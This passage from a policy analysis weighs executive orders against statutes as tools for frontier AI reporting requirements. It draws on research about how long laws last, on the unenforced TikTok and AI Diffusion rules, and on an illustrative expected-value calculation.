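Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* describes a related test covering every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass either chamber than bills to amend, fund, renew or create one. Ragusa gives several reasons. A repeal is close to a take-it-or-leave-it vote, so its sponsors have little to trade for support. People who benefit from a law organize to defend it, and the party that passed it does not want to give its rival a win. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health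 Care”*, a landmark law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls steadily.

Federal programs, which Congress can end or reshape without repealing a whole law, have shorter lives. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), which covered all 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, found that restructurings and terminations are common. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that changes came faster when control of Congress switched parties. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, put the yearly chance that a program ends or changes form at 4 to 5 percent in its first decade. Over four years, that compounds to 15 to 19 percent.

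This is close to the 20 percent estimate for an order like 14110, though the comparison is loose because the figure for programs includes changes short of termination. Still, it suggests that the gap in durability between orders and young laws used to be smaller than people assume, and that it widened when presidents began revoking orders in bulk.

A frontier AI statute passed in 2023 or 2024 would probably have remained formally in force until the end of 2026. Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in the 2024 elections, but they already controlled the House and so were not the newly risen majority that Ragusa associates with repeals. A repeal would also have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Reconciliation, the main way around the filibuster, is open only to measures that affect the budget. Republicans used it in 2025 to cut back many of the clean-energy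 tax credits in Biden's Inflation Reduction Act, less than three years after he signed it. Reporting duties have little effect on the budget, so they would have been harder to repeal this way.

On the other hand, a reporting law has few defenders. Companies and local politicians have billions of dollars at stake in the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and The Washington Times noted that Trump had left it alone. A frontier reporting law imposes costs on a few rich companies and spreads its benefits across everyone. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argue that conditions at the time of enactment, such as divided government, also affect whether Congress later changes a law. A law that passed with votes from both parties would be safer than one passed by one party alone.

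### What a statute can add

Congress can set penalties for violating a duty and fund the work it requires, but a president acting alone can do neither. Biden had to rely on the Defense Production Act's existing maximum fine of $10,000. The work had to be funded from agencies' existing budgets or with additional money from Congress.

Executive orders and statutes also differ in how courts enforce them. Order 14110 ended with a standard clause under which it created no right that anyone could enforce against the government. If the Commerce Department had never sent its questionnaire, nobody could have sued to make it do so. When a statute requires an agency to issue a rule by a certain date, someone harmed by the delay can sometimes get a court to compel the agency to act. *Executive Orders Under Judicial Scrutiny*, a study of federal litigation over orders issued since 1945, found that judges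 rarely hold an entire order unconstitutional but routinely limit the scope of orders.

Reporting duties set by statute can last a long time. The Softwood Lumber Act of 2008 required Homeland Security to report twice a year on whether Canada was keeping a trade agreement. Canada complied every time, but the department had to keep reporting because only Congress could end the duty. A statutory reporting duty for frontier AI would likewise have survived a change of president, whether it was still useful or had become outdated.

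A statute's force depends largely on whether it requires officials to act ("shall") or only permits them to ("may"). The Defense Production Act's power to demand information remained in law after Order 14110 was revoked, but officials apparently stopped using it on AI developers. A new law that only allowed the government to collect safety reports would also have gone unused under a president who did not want them.

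### Laws that went unenforced

The TikTok law is the strongest recent evidence against relying on a statute. Congress passed it in April 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The law gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, or roughly $850 billion for its approximately 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January.

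On the day he revoked Order 14110, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. The law allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump did not certify this, and he renewed the instruction several times during 2025. A joint venture with mostly American owners took over the business in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

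The law still had some force. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until 13 February 2025, despite Trump's order, and restored it only after the attorney general assured them that they would not be punished. The government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a later administration might have sued them. The threat of a ban probably also helped bring about the sale. AI developers faced no comparable risk after Trump revoked Order 14110.

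The AI Diffusion Rule was a finished regulation, which is supposed to be much harder to undo than an order. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 under the export-control statute. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It restricted exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold, but exempted open-weight models. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May.

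On 13 May, two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But it did not take the legal steps required to rescind it. A year later, GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935, 12 May 2026) found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested the decision.

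GAO had to decide whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The department argued that it had only described how it would use its discretion while it worked on a replacement. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not final. But it concluded that the refusal to enforce was final, applied to every company and removed obligations, so the department should have submitted it to Congress.

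The practical effect was small. GAO cannot make the department enforce the rule, and courts have mostly read the Act as barring lawsuits over failures to submit. Congress could vote to disapprove the nonenforcement policy, but the president could veto the resolution. If the 2024 reporting rule had been finalized, it too could have remained legally valid while the bureau meant to collect the reports ignored it.

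Statutes can also fail when agencies neglect them. In December 2022, Stanford HAI and Stanford's RegLab examined how well agencies had carried out Trump's two AI orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, searching for evidence across more than 200 agencies. They called the results "sobering" and found that agencies had implemented all three weakly and inconsistently, the statute no better than the orders. The White House budget office did not issue the memorandum required by the statute until Biden's order set a new deadline.

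Each of these duties failed because it depended on the executive branch to carry it out. A statute on frontier AI could reduce that dependence by making companies publish their safety reports, so that outsiders could see who had not complied, or by letting states sue. Neither measure would help much with secret information about training runs, which only the government can sensibly receive.

### Speed and the missing alternative

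Biden's order produced results quickly. The Commerce Department sent out its questionnaire 88 days after he signed the order. Congress passed no general safety statute for frontier developers in the next three years, so Biden had no such law ready to pass as an alternative in 2023. A president can also issue more orders than Congress can pass laws. By 24 April 2025, Trump had signed 178 executive orders and memoranda in his second term but only five laws, according to the American Presidency Project.

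Congress can also act quickly. The TikTok bill became law 50 days after its introduction, although officials had been arguing about the app for years. The early start Biden gained by using an executive order was of limited use because, by BIS's estimate, almost no model in use in 2024 exceeded the reporting threshold. It mostly gave his administration practice and some notice of larger training runs to come.

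Letting experts adjust the thresholds worked less well in practice than in theory. Political scientists call it "policy drift" when a policy's effects change because nobody has updated its rules to fit new circumstances. Galvin and Hacker call drift a ubiquitous form of policy change in the United States, because gridlock makes updates so difficult. A compute threshold fixed in a statute is clearly prone to it. Biden's order let the commerce secretary change the thresholds, but the department proposed only one set of changes and never finalized them.

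### Whether the order got in the way of a law

An executive order could do harm by making a statute less likely. Members of Congress might feel less need to act once the president has, or the subject might become associated with one party, which was Adam Thierer's complaint about Biden's order.

There is little evidence that the order relieved pressure on Congress to legislate. If it had, legislation should have become easier to pass after the revocation, but Congress has passed no frontier AI statute in the 22 months since. This is a weak test, because the new president and congressional majority were also less friendly to regulation. The order did not discourage California's legislature, which passed SB 1047 while the order was in force. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill and signed a frontier AI law, SB 53, only after the revocation, but SB 53 was also milder.

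The evidence on partisanship is stronger but mixed. The Republican platform called for repealing the order, while no party had done the same for the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Ragusa's work suggests this could matter because parties resist giving their rivals a win on an issue the rivals own. Yet Hawley, a Republican, later put the order's compute threshold into his bill with Blumenthal, and Trump returned to testing frontier models in 2026. Republicans seem to have rejected Biden's order more firmly than AI oversight itself. The order may have delayed their return to oversight by a year or so, though nobody can show what they would have done without it.

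### An illustration with made-up probabilities

A simple calculation can show how likely a statute had to be before it was the better bet. Suppose Biden could have either an order that was certain to take effect and last 1.2 years, as Order 14110 did, or a statute with a probability p of passing and a working life of T years. The statute's expected life is p × T, so it wins when

p × T > 1.2, or p > 1.2 ÷ T.

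The 1.2-year figure relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in October 2023 who would win the 2024 election. If the odds were even, and a Democratic president would have kept the order for at least another four years, its expected life was about 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 3.2 years. The table shows both figures.

| Working life of the statute (T) | Chance of passing needed to beat 1.2 years | Chance of passing needed to beat 3.2 years |
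|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 60% | Cannot win |
| 4 years | 30% | 80% |
| 10 years | 12% | 32% |
| 22 years | 5.5% | 15% |
| 40 years | 3% | 8% |

A constant yearly risk of 4.5 percent, the middle of Patashnik's range, implies a life of 22 years. A statute that would last that long but has only a 10 percent chance of passing has an expected life of 2.2 years. That is longer than the order actually lasted, but shorter than it seemed likely to last in 2023. If a hostile president stopped enforcing the statute after two years, T would be closer to 2, and the statute's expected life would be much shorter than the order's.

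The sum's worst fault is probably that it values every year equally. Suppose instead that each year of reporting is worth twice as much as the year before, because models keep getting more dangerous. Compare an order covering the first 1.2 years with a statute covering the four years from the end of year 1 to the end of year 5. To match the order, the statute would need only about a 4 percent chance of passing, compared with 30 percent if every year counted equally. A late statute can therefore still be the better choice, provided it arrives in time to matter.

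It also leaves out how strong the duties are. A statute that required tests before release might be worth several times as much per year as one that required only reports, but it would be harder to pass.

Biden could pursue both an order and a statute, and the administration said it wanted to. Signing the order first was a mistake only if it lowered the chance of a statute by more than 1.2 ÷ T, which is 5.5 percentage points for a statute lasting 22 years. If Congress had only a 5 percent chance of acting, the order could not have lowered it by that much. But if the chance was 30 percent and the order halved it, the 15-point drop means signing first was a mistake.

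### Combining the two

Several designs would keep some of an order's speed and flexibility while making the result harder to cancel.

Congress could put the reporting duty in a statute and let an agency set the threshold, but a hostile official could then raise the threshold until it covered nobody. To prevent this, Congress could set a starting figure, say 10^26 operations, that stays in force until the agency finishes a new one. The duty would then survive if the agency did nothing, and an agency that wanted to weaken it would have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. The statute could also let the agency add tests of a model's abilities.

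A president who cannot get a statute can try to finish a regulation early enough to avoid disapproval under the Congressional Review Act. The act lets a new Congress disapprove, by a simple majority in each house, rules that agencies finished late in the previous Congress. The agency may not then issue a similar rule without a new law. In 2017, the American Presidency Project counted 11 such disapprovals and similar actions among the 24 laws that Trump signed in his first 100 days. In Biden's last year, agencies had to finish rules by about August 2024 to avoid this risk. BIS did not propose its reporting rule until September, so a final version would have been open to quick disapproval. If BIS had finished the rule by July, the Trump administration would have had to repeal it through the normal process or leave it on the books without enforcing it.

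Congress could also create a testing body by law, with its own mission and budget. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have done this for the AI Safety Institute, but neither house passed it. If it had become law, a commerce secretary could not have changed the institute's purpose by announcement.

Creating an agency by statute does not guarantee its survival. Of 426 federal agencies established after 1946, 251 no longer existed by 1997, according to research by David Lewis described in *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly. One of them was the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the statute.
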